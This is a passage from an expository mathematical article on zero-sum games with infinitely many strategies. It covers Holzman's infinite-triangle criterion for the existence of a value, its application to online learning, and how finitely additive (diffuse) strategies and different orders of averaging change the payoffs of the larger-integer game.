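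The entries have a higher average when the rows are later than when the columns are later. So some position has a 1 in the table with later rows and a 0 in the table with later columns. Suppose this position is in the third row and fifth column. Then the third row from any of these times beats the fifth column from every earlier time and loses to the one from every later time. Taking rows and columns from alternate times gives an infinite triangle.

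If the VC dimension is infinite, the lists may have to grow without limit. There are then infinitely many possible tables, so Ramsey's theorem no longer applies.

### Holzman's proof

Holzman works in the other direction and constructs nearly optimal strategies for a countable game without an infinite triangle. If player 2 is limited to the first $n$ columns, only $2^n$ different rows are possible, so the game is in effect finite and has a value $v_n$. Player 2 gets more options as $n$ grows, so $v_n$ cannot rise and converges to some number $v$. In the full game, player 2 can still use the optimal strategy for the first $n$ columns and concede no more than $v_n$. Since this holds for every $n$, the upper value is at most $v$.

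We still have to show that player 1 can guarantee nearly $v$. Let $p_n$ be an optimal strategy for player 1 when player 2 has only the first $n$ columns. This strategy wins with probability at least $v$ against each of those columns. We would like to take a limit of the strategies $p_n$, but their probability may move to rows ever further down the table, as it does in the larger-integer game.

To keep track of this probability, Holzman treats each row as an infinite list of 0s and 1s, and counts two rows as close if they agree on a long initial run of entries. The set of all such lists is compact. In any sequence of lists, infinitely many have the same first entry, infinitely many of those also have the same second entry, and so on, which gives a subsequence that converges entry by entry. The probability distributions over these lists also form a compact set, so a subsequence of the $p_n$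 converges to a distribution $P$ whose probabilities still add up to 1. However, $P$ may assign some probability to limiting rows that are not in the original table.

A random row drawn from $P$ has a 1 in any given column with probability at least $v$, because the same is true of $p_n$ for that column once $n$ is large enough, and the probability of a 1 in a single column is preserved in the limit.

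In the larger-integer game, naming $n$ corresponds to a row of $n$ 1s followed by 0s. These rows converge to a row of only 1s, which would amount to naming infinity. Player 1 cannot do that, so the last task is to determine when rows in the game can replace a limiting row.

### Replacing the limiting rows

Holzman has a separate condition for countable games that makes the replacement easy. It uses an enlarged table, which adds every row that can be made from an existing row by changing some 1s to 0s. Each new row is no better than the row it came from, so the additions don't affect what player 1 can achieve. The condition covers every sequence of rows in the enlarged table in which each row wins wherever the row before it wins, and in at least one more column. For each such sequence, there must be a row that wins wherever any row of the sequence wins.

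This condition guarantees that the enlarged table contains all its limiting rows, so for each limiting row, player 1 can use an original row that wins at least as often. The game then has a value, and player 1 has a strategy that attains it. Exchanging the players gives a similar condition under which player 2 has an optimal strategy.

The larger-integer game fails the condition because no single integer beats every number that at least one of 1, 2, 3 and so on beats. The integer-matching game meets it because each row contains a single 1, so there is no infinite sequence of improving rows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If player 2 may also name infinity in the larger-integer game, the value is 0 even though player 1's rows still fail the condition.

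Adding the inferior rows is essential. In another of Holzman's examples, player 2 names a red or a blue integer. Player 1 chooses a positive integer $n$ and a colour, and wins against the integers from 1 to $n$ in that colour and against $n$ itself in the other. No row beats every integer that a different row beats, so without the extra rows there would be nothing to check. Yet the game has no value, because its lower value is 0 and its upper value is 1/2. The lower value is 0 because each row has only finitely many 1s, so player 2 can find an integer that almost certainly wins. The upper value is 1/2 because player 1 can guess the likelier colour and name a large $n$.

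When the condition fails, player 1 may still be able to replace a limiting row $z$ by a mixture of real rows. The mixture must win with probability at least $1-ε$ in every column where $z$ has a 1. If a sequence of real rows converges to $z$, each of these columns has a 1 in all but finitely many rows of the sequence. Holzman shows that the game restricted to these rows and columns has value 1 unless it contains an infinite triangle.

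His argument uses the condition above with the players exchanged. If the smaller game fails this condition, there is an infinite set of rows such that, for any finite number of them, some column beats them all. To build a triangle from these rows, we alternate between the players. We pick one of the rows, then a column that beats it. This column beats only finitely many rows, so some row in the set beats the column. Next we pick a column that beats both rows chosen so far, then a row that beats both columns, and so on. Each new strategy beats all the opponent's earlier ones, so the result is a copy of the larger-integer game.

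If there is no triangle, the smaller game therefore has a value. That value must be 1, because any mixed strategy of player 2 puts nearly all its probability on finitely many columns. Together these columns beat only finitely many rows, so player 1 can choose one of the other rows and almost certainly win. Hence some mixture of rows wins with probability at least $1-ε$ in every column, as required.

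For example, suppose player 1 wins whenever the players name different integers. Each row of the payoff matrix has a single 0, and the rows converge to a row of 1s. If player 1 chooses uniformly at random among 100 integers, the expected payoff is within 0.01 of that limiting row in every column. In the larger-integer game the rows have the same limit, but no mixture of rows comes close to it in every column.

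To finish the proof, player 1 draws a row from $P$, then a real row from the mixture that replaces it. Against any column, the row from $P$ has a 1 with probability at least $v$, and its replacement then wins with probability at least $1-ε$. Player 1 therefore wins with probability at least $v(1-ε)$. Since $ε$ can be arbitrarily small, the lower value is at least $v$, and the game has value $v$.

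The uncountable case follows from the turn-taking construction that Hanneke and colleagues used. If an uncountable game has no value, the pure strategies chosen over all turns, finitely many at each, form a countable subgame that also has no value. By the countable case, that subgame contains an infinite triangle.

### Tests that only require counting

It may be hard to check a table for an infinite triangle directly. Holzman lists four simple conditions, any one of which rules it out:

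- All but finitely many rows contain only finitely many 0s.
- Some fixed number limits how many 1s there are in each row, with at most finitely many exceptions.
- Some fixed number limits how many 0s there are in each column, with at most finitely many exceptions.
- All but finitely many columns contain only finitely many 1s.

In an infinite triangle, row $i$ has $i$ 1s and infinitely many 0s, while column $j$ has $j-1$ 0s and infinitely many 1s. This is why two of the tests require a fixed limit and the other two require only a finite count. Each row of the larger-integer game has finitely many 1s, but no single limit holds for every row.

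The test for 1s in the columns is Dulmage and Peck's condition for win-lose games, with finitely many exceptions allowed. It applies, for example, to the game that player 1 wins exactly when neither integer is more than twice the other. If player 2 chooses $n$, player 1 wins only with the integers from $n/2$ to $2n$. The value is 0, because player 2 can choose uniformly among the first $N$ powers of 5, for any $N$. No integer is within a factor of 2 of more than one of these powers, so player 1 wins with probability at most $1/N$.

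A game can fail all four tests and still contain no infinite triangle. Suppose player 1 names a finite set of positive integers whose size is at most its smallest member, such as {3, 50, 900}, and wins if the set contains player 2's integer. In an infinite triangle, every set $a_i$ would contain $b_1$, so its smallest member would be at most $b_1$ and it would have at most $b_1$ members. But $a_i$ would also contain the $i$ different integers $b_1, \ldots, b_i$, which is impossible once $i$ exceeds $b_1$.

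This family of sets comes from Holzman's work on infinite series, which also suggests how player 2 should play. Let player 2 name each $n$ up to $N$ with a probability proportional to $1/n$. If the smallest member of player 1's set is $k$, the set has at most $k$ members, each with a probability of at most $1/k$ divided by

$$H_N = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots + \frac1N.$$

Player 1 therefore wins with probability at most $1/H_N$. This bound tends to 0 very slowly, and player 2 has to use integers up to 12,367 to bring it below 10%. The game has triangles of every finite size and an infinite VC dimension, since player 1 can name any nonempty subset of the integers from $k$ to $2k-1$. Holzman's theorem therefore covers this game, but the earlier theorem doesn't.

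Counting 1s can also show that a table contains a triangle. Suppose the proportion of 1s among the first $n$ entries is eventually at most about 0.4 in every row and at least about 0.6 in every column. An infinite table can satisfy both conditions, although a finite square table cannot, because its rows and columns have the same average. Holzman proved that any such infinite table must contain an infinite triangle. Player 2 can hold any mixed strategy of player 1 to a winning probability of at most about 0.4 by choosing evenly among the first $n$ columns for a large enough $n$. Player 1 can likewise win with probability at least about 0.6 against any mixed strategy of player 2 by choosing evenly among the first $n$ rows. The game therefore has no value, so by the theorem it contains a copy of Wald's game.

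### Online learning

Hanneke and colleagues needed their theorem for online learning, in which a learner repeatedly predicts a yes-or-no label and then sees the correct one. The learner has a set of hypotheses, each assigning a label to every possible case. In the related game, the learner picks a hypothesis, an opponent picks a case with a label, and the learner wins if the two labels agree. Nick Littlestone showed in the 1980s that, if one of the hypotheses is always right, the learner can keep the total number of mistakes below a fixed limit exactly when a measure now called the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite Littlestone dimension limits the size of triangles in the game, so the game has a value. Hanneke and colleagues used this to show that majority votes among a limited number of hypotheses can keep mistakes within a constant factor of the minimum.

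### Payoffs other than wins and losses

If payoffs can take many values, a triangle may be harmful even if its entries vary. Daskalakis and Golowich (2021) extended the result of Hanneke and colleagues to payoffs between 0 and 1 in *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning*. They look for infinite triangles in which all payoffs above the diagonal are within $β$ of a number $u$, and all the others are within $β$ of a larger number $u'$. If $u'$ exceeds $u$ by at least $α$, the lower and upper values of that subgame differ by at least $α - 2β$, for the same reason as in Wald's game.

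They also proved a converse for games with a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale, the numerical-payoff counterpart of a finite VC dimension. For a fixed constant $C$ greater than 2, if no infinite triangle has a difference of at least $α$ with $β = α/C$, the lower and upper values differ by at most $4α$. They proved this by rounding the payoffs to finitely many levels and then applying Ramsey's theorem much as before. It follows that if there are no such triangles for any $α$ above 0, the game and all its subgames have a value. In particular, every online-learnable game has a value.

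According to Holzman, Steve Hanneke has since removed the condition on the fat-shattering dimension. In Hanneke's version, a bounded zero-sum game and all its subgames have a value exactly when the game has no infinite triangle with a gap between its two sides. A triangle has a gap if the least upper bound of the payoffs above the diagonal is smaller than the greatest lower bound of those below it. This condition rules out the same triangles as that of Daskalakis and Golowich, because by Ramsey's theorem any infinite triangle with a gap contains another in which the payoffs on each side are almost constant.

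In the version of the larger-integer game where the winner receives 1 divided by the smaller integer, every infinite triangle has payoffs as close to 0 as desired on both sides of the diagonal. No gap separates the two sides, so every subgame has a value. If the winner receives an extra 0.1, player 1's payoffs are all below −0.1 on one side and above 0.1 on the other. The game then has a lower value of −0.1 and an upper value of 0.1.

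## What changes if probabilities need only add up over finitely many events?

In the larger-integer game, some integer almost certainly wins against any given countably additive strategy. If strategies need only be finitely additive, a player can have one that beats each integer with probability 1, but the expected payoff may not be determined when both players use such strategies.

### Finitely additive probabilities

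A finitely additive probability $\mu$ on the positive integers gives every set $A$ of integers a number $\mu(A)$ from 0 to 1. The set of all integers gets 1, and

$$\mu(A \cup B) = \mu(A) + \mu(B)$$

whenever $A$ and $B$ have no member in common. Repeated use of this rule covers any finite number of disjoint sets, but not infinitely many. Some authors call these probabilities charges, as in *Zero-sum games with charges* (Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva, 2016).

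A finitely additive probability is diffuse if it gives each integer probability 0. Every finite set then has probability 0, so the integers from $m$ upwards have probability 1 for every $m$. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* restates the known result that any finitely additive probability on the integers splits uniquely into a diffuse part and a countably additive part.

To construct a diffuse probability, we can start from the uniform distribution on the integers from 1 to $n$, which gives a set $A$ the probability

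$$\frac{|A \cap \{1,\ldots,n\}|}{n},$$

where the bars count members. As $n$ grows, this fraction tends to 1/2 for the even numbers and to 1/10 for the multiples of 10. For a single integer it is at most $1/n$, so it tends to 0. It also tends to 0 for the perfect squares, since only about $\sqrt{n}$ of the first $n$ integers are squares.

For some sets, however, the fraction has no limit. The integers whose first digit is 1 make up 1/9 of the integers up to 9, 99 and 999. But they make up 11 of the first 19 integers, 111 of the first 199 and 1,111 of the first 1,999, so the fraction keeps moving between 1/9 and about 5/9.

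A generalised limit gives these sets a probability as well. It assigns a number LIM $x_n$ to every bounded sequence, and this number is the ordinary limit whenever there is one. The generalised limit of a sum of two sequences is the sum of their generalised limits, and multiplying a sequence by a constant multiplies its generalised limit by the same constant. If a sequence eventually stays between two bounds, its generalised limit lies between them too. We can now define

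$$\mu(A) = \mathrm{LIM}\; \frac{|A \cap \{1,\ldots,n\}|}{n}.$$

If $A$ and $B$ are disjoint, their fractions add up for every $n$, so their generalised limits also add up, and $\mu$ is finitely additive. $\mu$ gives the even numbers probability 1/2 and every single integer probability 0. It is not countably additive, because the probabilities of the single integers sum to 0 while the set of all integers has probability 1.

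Generalised limits exist by the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends the ordinary limit from convergent sequences to all bounded ones. Capraro uses the same theorem to extend limiting frequencies to all sets of integers. The theorem's proof needs a form of the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many arbitrary choices without a rule for making them. Any other construction would also need some form of choice, since set theorists have found models in which the other usual axioms hold but no diffuse probability on all sets of integers exists. The proof therefore gives no way to calculate $\mu$ for every set. The integers that begin with 1 can have any probability from 1/9 to 5/9, depending on the generalised limit.

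In the larger-integer game, a strategy need not assign a probability to every set of integers. *Best-Response Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2020) allows strategies that assign probabilities to only some sets. One such strategy gives probability 0 to every finite set and probability 1 to every set that omits only finitely many integers. It leaves the probability of the even numbers undefined, and it can be defined without the axiom of choice. It still determines the result against any single integer, because only finitely many integers fail to beat that integer. Milchtaich interprets a strategy of this kind as "the choice of a very large number".

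### Averaging a payoff

Expected payoffs require averages, and for bounded payoffs these need only finite additivity. Suppose a payoff $f(n)$ always lies between −1 and 1. We divide this range into bands of width ε and round every payoff down to the bottom of its band. The rounded payoff takes only finitely many values, so its average is a finite sum of values times probabilities. Rounding changes no payoff by more than ε, and as ε shrinks, the averages converge to a single number. This is the integral of $f$ with respect to $\mu$, written

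$$\int f(n)\, d\mu(n).$$

If $f(n)$ tends to a limit, its integral under any diffuse probability is that limit, because for any $ε > 0$, $f(n)$ is within $ε$ of the limit for all but finitely many $n$, and the exceptions have total probability 0.

In the one-player game where strategy $n$ pays $1 - 1/n$, a diffuse strategy earns exactly 1, which no countably additive strategy does. Allowing diffuse strategies also gives the integer-matching game an exact equilibrium. If player 2's strategy is diffuse, every guess by player 1 is right with probability 0, so player 2's expected loss is exactly 0. Player 1 can name any integer in this equilibrium.

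### A limit for escaping probability

We can describe a finitely additive probability by a list that assigns each set of integers a number from 0 to 1. Two lists are near each other if their entries are close for a chosen finite collection of sets. By Tychonov's theorem, the set of all such lists is compact, even though each list has uncountably many entries. Not every list describes a probability, but Khan and colleagues point out that limits preserve finite additivity. Each instance of the additivity rule involves only three entries, those for disjoint sets $A$ and $B$ and for their union $A \cup B$, so a limit of lists that satisfy the rule also satisfies it. The finitely additive probabilities therefore form a compact set. Countable additivity involves infinitely many entries at once and can be lost in a limit.

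Compactness guarantees convergent subsequences in a finite-dimensional space, but not here. The pure strategies 1, 2, 3, ... have no convergent subsequence. Given any subsequence, let $A$ contain every other member of it. The probability of $A$ then alternates between 0 and 1 along the subsequence. But the pure strategies do accumulate at some finitely additive probability $\mu$, meaning that for any finite collection of sets and any tolerance, infinitely many pure strategies give every set in the collection a probability within that tolerance of its probability under $\mu$.

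Since a pure strategy gives every set probability 0 or 1, so does $\mu$, and it therefore gives probability 1 either to the even numbers or to the odd numbers. Each pure strategy gives probability 0 to all integers but one, so $\mu$ gives every integer probability 0, which makes it diffuse. The uniform distributions on 1 to $n$ also accumulate at diffuse probabilities, but these give the even numbers probability 1/2.

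Along the sequence of pure strategies, the probability of each single integer still tends to zero, but a limiting strategy can now assign the missing probability to infinite sets of integers. The equilibria $(1,1), (2,2), (3,3), \ldots$ of the cut-off games therefore accumulate at a pair of diffuse strategies.

### The larger-integer game with a diffuse player

Suppose player 2's strategy $\nu$ is diffuse and player 1 names $m$. Player 2's integer is larger than $m$ with probability 1, so player 1's payoff is −1 for every $m$. This holds for any diffuse $\nu$, whether it resembles a uniform choice or uses only powers of 2.

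Player 1 does no better with a countably additive mixed strategy. Such a strategy puts all but an arbitrarily small share of its probability on finitely many integers, each of which loses for certain, so player 1's expected payoff is again −1.

Now suppose player 1's strategy $\mu$ is diffuse too. To find player 1's expected payoff, we have to average $u(m,n)$ over both players' integers. If we average over player 1's integer first, we hold player 2's integer $n$ fixed. Player 1's integer is larger than $n$ with probability 1, so the inner average is 1 for every $n$:

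$$\int \left[ \int u(m,n)\, d\mu(m) \right] d\nu(n) = \int 1\, d\nu(n) = 1.$$

If we average over player 2's integer first, we hold player 1's integer $m$ fixed. Player 2's integer is larger than $m$ with probability 1, so the inner average is −1 for every $m$:

$$\int \left[ \int u(m,n)\, d\nu(n) \right] d\mu(m) = \int (-1)\, d\mu(m) = -1.$$

Both calculations are correct, but player 1 wins for certain in one and loses for certain in the other. Capraro notes that the advantage goes to the player whose integer we average over first.

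Uniform distributions show how the order comes to matter. Let player 1 choose evenly among the integers from 1 to $M$, and player 2 among those from 1 to $N$. Player 1's expected payoff is

$$1 - \frac{N}{M} \;\text{ if } M \ge N, \qquad \frac{M}{N} - 1 \;\text{ if } M \le N.$$

If $M$ goes to infinity first and $N$ second, the payoff tends to 1. In the reverse order, it tends to −1. If both grow together with $M = N$, the payoff stays at 0, and with $M = 2N$ it stays at 1/2. Averaging over player 1's integer first amounts to letting player 1's range become infinitely larger than player 2's.

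If the strategies are only partly diffuse, the payoffs under the two orders differ by less. Suppose each player tosses a fair coin, plays a diffuse strategy if it lands heads, and otherwise plays the countably additive strategy that gives $n$ the probability $2^{-n}$. If only one player is diffuse, that player wins, and since this is equally likely to be either player, the two cases cancel. If neither is diffuse, the expected payoff is 0. Both are diffuse with probability 1/4, and player 1's payoff is then 1 or −1, depending on the order, so the overall payoff is 1/4 or −1/4. In general, if the diffuse parts have weights $a$ and $b$, the payoffs under the two orders differ by $2ab$.

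### Why Fubini's theorem fails

By Fubini's theorem, the order of averaging doesn't matter when payoffs are bounded and probabilities are countably additive (the theorem also requires a technical condition on the payoffs, which always holds in countable games). For countably additive mixed strategies $p$ and $q$ in the larger-integer game, both orders give the same double series, with terms $p_m q_n u(m,n)$. The absolute values of these terms have a finite sum, so we can add the terms in any order. When both strategies are diffuse, every $p_m$ and $q_n$ is 0, so the series gives no information about the payoff.

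If the players choose independently, their strategies $\mu$ and $\nu$ give probability $\mu(A)\nu(B)$ to each rectangle, the event that player 1's integer is in a set $A$ and player 2's is in a set $B$. We can divide the event "player 1's integer is larger" into infinitely many rectangles, one for each integer that player 2 might name. Each has probability 0, because player 2 names any particular integer with probability 0. Countable additivity would give the event probability 0, but finite additivity allows it to have positive probability. The strategies alone therefore do not determine the payoff, and we need a further rule to choose it.

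If payoffs shrink fast enough, finitely many rectangles are enough to make both orders of averaging agree. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* gives a variant of the larger-integer game, no longer zero-sum, in which a player who wins with the integer $m$ receives $1/m$ and a player who loses or ties receives 0. Wins with integers above 100 pay less than 0.01, so ignoring them changes the average by less than 0.01. The remaining wins for each player form finitely many rectangles, one for each winning integer up to 100. Raising the cut-off makes the error as small as we like, so both orders of averaging must agree. This variant has no countably additive equilibrium, but every pair of diffuse strategies is an equilibrium in which both players receive 0.

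The problem is easy to overlook. According to Khan and colleagues, Samuel Karlin claimed in 1950 that every zero-sum game on the unit square with a bounded measurable payoff has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies. They report that in 1970 Yanovskaya traced the mistake in Karlin's claim to an implicit use of Fubini's theorem. Yanovskaya suggested reading the result as a statement about games in which one player moves first and the other responds. In the larger-integer game, each order of averaging favours the player who responds.

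The existence theorem for compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs still does not apply, because the strategy sets are compact but the payoffs are discontinuous. If player 2's diffuse strategy is fixed and payoffs are calculated by averaging over player 1's integer first, every pure strategy of player 1 earns −1, but the diffuse strategies at which the pure strategies accumulate earn 1. If player 2's integer is averaged first, the same jump occurs when player 2's strategy varies and player 1's stays fixed. Capraro and Scarsini give an example of this kind of jump on the set of all integers.

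### Can anyone play such a strategy?

No physical device can choose an integer according to a diffuse probability. Suppose a machine prints its chosen integer at one digit per second. Only finitely many integers are short enough to print within $k$ seconds. Each of them has probability 0, so the probability that the machine finishes within $k$ seconds is also 0, however large $k$ is. By contrast, a player who tosses a coin until it lands heads will almost certainly finish within a few dozen tosses.

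One way around this is to treat a mixed strategy as a description of what others believe about a player. Milchtaich takes this view and concludes that a mixed strategy need not be "playable in any sense", because the player chooses an ordinary action and the strategy is only an outside, possibly incomplete, description of that choice. In equilibrium, for each fixed positive amount, the strategy must give probability 0 to the set of actions that fall short of the best attainable payoff by at least that amount.

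Finitely additive strategies work well in one of Milchtaich's examples. A buyer makes an offer for an item worth 1 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, who accepts any positive price. The buyer wants to pay as little as possible, but there is no smallest positive price. A finitely additive strategy can assign probability 1 to the interval (0, ε) for every ε > 0. This represents offering a positive price arbitrarily close to 0, and the expected profits are exactly 1 for the buyer and 0 for the seller.

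The description is harder to accept in the larger-integer game. If each player believes that the other's integer has a diffuse distribution, each expects to lose for certain whatever integer they name. All integers are then equally good, so the strategies meet Milchtaich's condition for an equilibrium. But the two expected payoffs of −1 add up to −2, while the actual payoffs must add up to 0. Milchtaich finds the same result in Ville's 1938 game, where the larger number from 0 to 1 wins, except that 1 loses to every smaller number. Milchtaich interprets −1 as the payoff each player expects from each possible action, not as an equilibrium payoff, and holds that an outside observer could not work out the equilibrium payoffs from the two strategies.

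The idea that beliefs need only be finitely additive goes back to Bruno de Finetti, whom Capraro and Scarsini cite for the foundations of such probabilities. De Finetti measured a person's belief in an event by the price at which they would buy or sell a bet on it, and required that no finite collection of such bets guarantee a loss. This rules out prices that violate finite additivity. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are disjoint events and someone's price for a bet on "$A$ or $B$" exceeds the sum of their prices for separate bets on $A$ and $B$. An opponent can sell them the combined bet, buy the two separate ones, and keep the difference. Violating countable additivity guarantees a loss only with infinitely many bets. Someone with a diffuse belief would give away a ticket that pays 1 if the integer is 7, and likewise for any other integer, but they are certain to lose only if they give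 away all the tickets.

Diffuse beliefs can still cause a certain loss with just two bets if one is made later than the other. Suppose player 1 regards both integers as diffuse and, by symmetry, puts the chance of winning at 1/2. Player 1 pays 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 after a win, then learns their own integer. Whatever it is, the chance of winning is now 0, so player 1 would sell the ticket back for nothing and lose 0.5 for certain. De Finetti called this feature of finitely additive probabilities non-conglomerability. The probability of an event may lie outside the range of its conditional probabilities, even though one of the conditions must hold. Capraro relates the effect of the order of integration to non-conglomerability.

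One can also interpret a diffuse strategy as shorthand for play in very large finite games. Stinchcombe (2005) considers limits of approximate equilibria as the finite sets of available strategies grow to eventually include any given strategy. These limits may lie outside the original strategy sets, and Stinchcombe lists three ways to add them, one of which is to allow finitely additive strategies.

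Players can imitate any finitely additive strategy as long as only the probabilities of finitely many sets matter. Suppose a strategy gives the even numbers probability 1/2, the multiples of 3 probability 1/3, and the integers above 1,000,000 probability 1. Choosing with equal probability among the six integers from 1,000,001 to 1,000,006 matches all three. The same method works for any finite collection of sets, because the sets divide the integers into finitely many classes. The player picks one integer from each class that has positive probability and gives it the probability of its class.

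But an opponent who knows the imitation can name 1,000,007 and win. For any finite list of integers fixed in advance, there is a playable strategy that beats them, whereas a single diffuse strategy beats every integer. This difference disappears in the cut-off game, because the opponent has no larger integer to name.

Khan and colleagues think that this second interpretation answers the usual objections to finite additivity. They argue that an objection has force in game theory only if it includes "a principled repudiation of the validity of finite approximations to games". In the larger-integer game, however, the finite approximations don't settle who wins. We can imitate two diffuse strategies on any finite collection of sets using integers chosen so that player 1's are all larger than player 2's, or all smaller. The same pair of strategies is therefore both a limit of play in which player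 1 always wins and a limit of play in which player 1 always loses.

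## What payoff should two finitely additive strategies receive?

Karlin's 1950 existence claim for games on the unit square fails because the two players' best replies use different orders of averaging. To find a best reply, player 1 first averages over player 2's choices to get the payoff of each of player 1's strategies, then averages over those strategies. Player 2 averages in the reverse order. If the two orders give different payoffs, the players are in effect optimising in two different games.

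Khan and colleagues refute the claim with a game in which the players choose numbers from 0 to infinity. A similar game works with integers. When player 1 names $m$ and player 2 names $n$, let player 1 receive the usual 1, 0 or −1 plus an extra $1/n - 1/m$. Naming a larger integer is strictly better whatever the opponent does, so every best reply is diffuse. Against a diffuse player 2, naming $m$ earns $-1 - 1/m$, so a diffuse strategy earns −1. The same is true for player 2, so when both use diffuse strategies, both are playing best replies and both expect −1, although their payoffs must add up to 0.

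Giving two finitely additive strategies a single payoff requires a joint probability for pairs of integers. A product extension is a joint finitely additive probability that assigns every rectangle A × B the first strategy's probability of A times the second strategy's probability of B. Averaging over one player's integer and then the other's gives a product extension in either order, and there can be many others. For two diffuse strategies in the larger-integer game, the expected payoff can be any number from −1 to 1, depending on which product extension is used.

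### Fixing the order of averaging

The simplest remedy is to use the same order of integration for every pair of strategies and for both players, which gives every bounded zero-sum game a value. In *On a Theorem of De Finetti, Oddsmaking, and Game Theory*, Heath and Sudderth (1972) generalised von Neumann's theorem by extending de Finetti's result about betting odds that guarantee a loss.

We can use the tools of the previous sections to prove that a countable game has a value. Suppose we compute payoffs by averaging over player 2's integer first. Let $v_k$ be the value of the game in which player 1 has only the first $k$ strategies, which exists by Wald's theorem. As $k$ grows, $v_k$ rises to the lower value $L$ of the full game, so player 1 can guarantee any amount below $L$. Player 2 has a strategy $\nu_k$ that holds each of the first $k$ strategies to at most $v_k + 1/k$. Because the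 finitely additive probabilities form a compact set, the strategies $\nu_k$ have an accumulation point $\nu$, against which no pure strategy of player 1 earns more than $L$. A mixed strategy of player 1 earns an average of these amounts, so it also earns at most $L$. The value is therefore $L$, and $\nu$ attains it.

The same argument with the other order gives the upper value $U$. In the larger-integer game, the value is therefore −1 if we average over player 2's integer first and +1 if we average over player 1's first. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the two orders give 1/3 and 3/7. Flesch and colleagues showed that a countable zero-sum game has a value in countably additive strategies exactly when the two orders give the same value.

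Khan and colleagues conclude that averaging in sequence does not represent payoffs correctly unless the game is in effect compact and continuous. But their counterexample uses a different order for each player's payoff. If both payoffs are calculated in the same order, they always add up to 0. The real weakness of the rule is that the order decides who wins, and nothing in the larger-integer game favours one order over the other.

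### Setting a payoff where the orders disagree

Elena Yanovskaya in 1970 and Jürgen Kindler in 1983 treated the two players alike. As Flesch and colleagues describe their rule, the payoff for a pair of strategies is the usual expected payoff if both orders of integration give the same number, and an arbitrary fixed number $c$ otherwise.

This rule also gives every bounded zero-sum game a value. Suppose $c$ lies between $L$ and $U$. Player 1 has a strategy that earns at least $U$ against every pure strategy of player 2, by the argument above with the players exchanged. When player 1 uses it, the payoff is at least $U$ if the orders agree and $c$ if they disagree, so player 1 can guarantee $c$. Player 2 can hold player 1 to $c$ in the same way. If $c$ lies outside this range, the value is whichever of $L$ and $U$ is closer to $c$.

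In the larger-integer game, whichever $c$ we choose from −1 to 1 is therefore the value, just as the payoff we chose for two infinities was the value when we added infinity as a strategy.

The rule can also give strange payoffs when players rarely use diffuse strategies. Suppose player 1 names 1 with probability 0.99, player 2 names 2 with probability 0.99, and each plays a diffuse strategy otherwise. The two orders of integration give player 1 expected payoffs of −0.98 and −0.9802. Because these differ slightly, the rule replaces them with $c$, which could be 0 or even 1, although no product extension gives either payoff.

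In the Sion–Wolfe game, the undetermined case is the one in which both players choose a number just below 1/2. Let $t$ be player 1's payoff in that case. If each player has only three relevant choices, the game is:

| | Player 2: just below 1/2 | Player 2: 1/2 | Player 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1: just below 1/2 | $t$ | −1 | 1 |
| Player 1: 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The game's value is $(2+t)/(5+2t)$, which rises from the lower value, 1/3, at $t = -1$ to the upper value, 3/7, at $t = 1$. At $t = 0$ it is 2/5, as when both players use the same even grid. Khan and colleagues report that Yanovskaya's solution gives a payoff of $\sqrt{2}-1$, about 0.414. The game has this value when $t = \sqrt{2}-1$, the only $t$ in the range for which the undetermined case has the same payoff as the whole game.

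Khan and colleagues object that such a solution depends on a tie-breaking convention instead of the strategic logic of the game, since the fixed payoff may be unrelated to nearby payoffs. They also repeat the objection about strictly dominated strategies that they raised against sharing rules, but grant that the payoffs are well defined and add up to 0 in zero-sum games.

### Averaging the two orders

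Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proposed in 1996 to take a weighted average of the payoffs under the two orders. Let $w$ be the weight on averaging over player 1's integer first. Two diffuse strategies in the larger-integer game then give player 1

$$w \cdot 1 + (1-w)(-1) = 2w - 1.$$

The value of the game is also $2w-1$. If player 1 is diffuse and player 2 is diffuse with probability $b$, player 1 receives $(1-b) + b(2w-1)$, which is at least $2w-1$. Player 2 can hold player 1 to this amount by being diffuse. Equal weights treat the players alike and give a value of 0. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) use Wald's game in *A Fair Minimax Theorem for Two-Person (Zero-Sum) Games Involving Finitely Additive Strategies* to examine how the minimax theorem depends on the number of pure strategies.

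The proof for a fixed order does not carry over to other games. Every pure strategy of player 1 still earns at most $L$ against player 2's limiting strategy $\nu$, but this bounds player 1's mixed strategies only in the part of the average that integrates over player 2's integer first. In the other part, player 1 may earn more than $L$. Schervish and Seidenfeld therefore needed an extra condition to prove that a value exists. As Capraro and Scarsini report it, player 1 must have a maxmin strategy such that every good reply by player 2 is close to one of finitely many strategies. Khan and colleagues complain that it is hard to tell which games satisfy this condition.

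Agreeing on a rule does not guarantee a value, as Flesch and colleagues show with another rule for the larger-integer game. They take an infinite sequence of different diffuse strategies and rank all finitely additive strategies so that each member of the sequence ranks above all earlier members and every strategy outside the sequence. For any pair of strategies, they average first over the integer of the player whose strategy ranks higher, or over player 1's if the strategies are the same. Whatever strategy player 1 commits to, player 2 can choose a higher-ranking one from the sequence and win 1, and player 1 can do the same to player 2. The players are now playing Wald's game with diffuse strategies in place of integers, so the lower value is again −1 and the upper value +1.

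In another of their examples, the two orders agree even though the payoff is undetermined. Player 1 wins with an odd integer if it is at least as large as player 2's, and with an even integer if it is no larger than player 2's. Suppose both players are diffuse and player 1 is equally likely to choose an odd or an even integer. Averaging over player 1's integer first, player 1 wins with every odd integer and loses with every even one. Averaging over player 2's first, the reverse is true. Both orders give player 1 a winning probability of 1/2, and so does every weighted average of them.

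Other product extensions give player 1 any winning probability from 0 to 1. If player 2 names 1,000, player 1 wins with 10,000 and loses with 100. We can find similar pairs among arbitrarily large integers, so the same two diffuse strategies are compatible with player 1 winning with probability 1 or with probability 0.

### Payoffs that leave nothing to choose

A more cautious remedy is to consider only games in which all product extensions give the same payoff. This holds if, for every ε above 0, we can divide each player's strategies into finitely many classes so that payoffs vary by at most ε within each combination of classes. Each combination is a rectangle, so independent play fixes its probability and determines the expected payoff to within ε.

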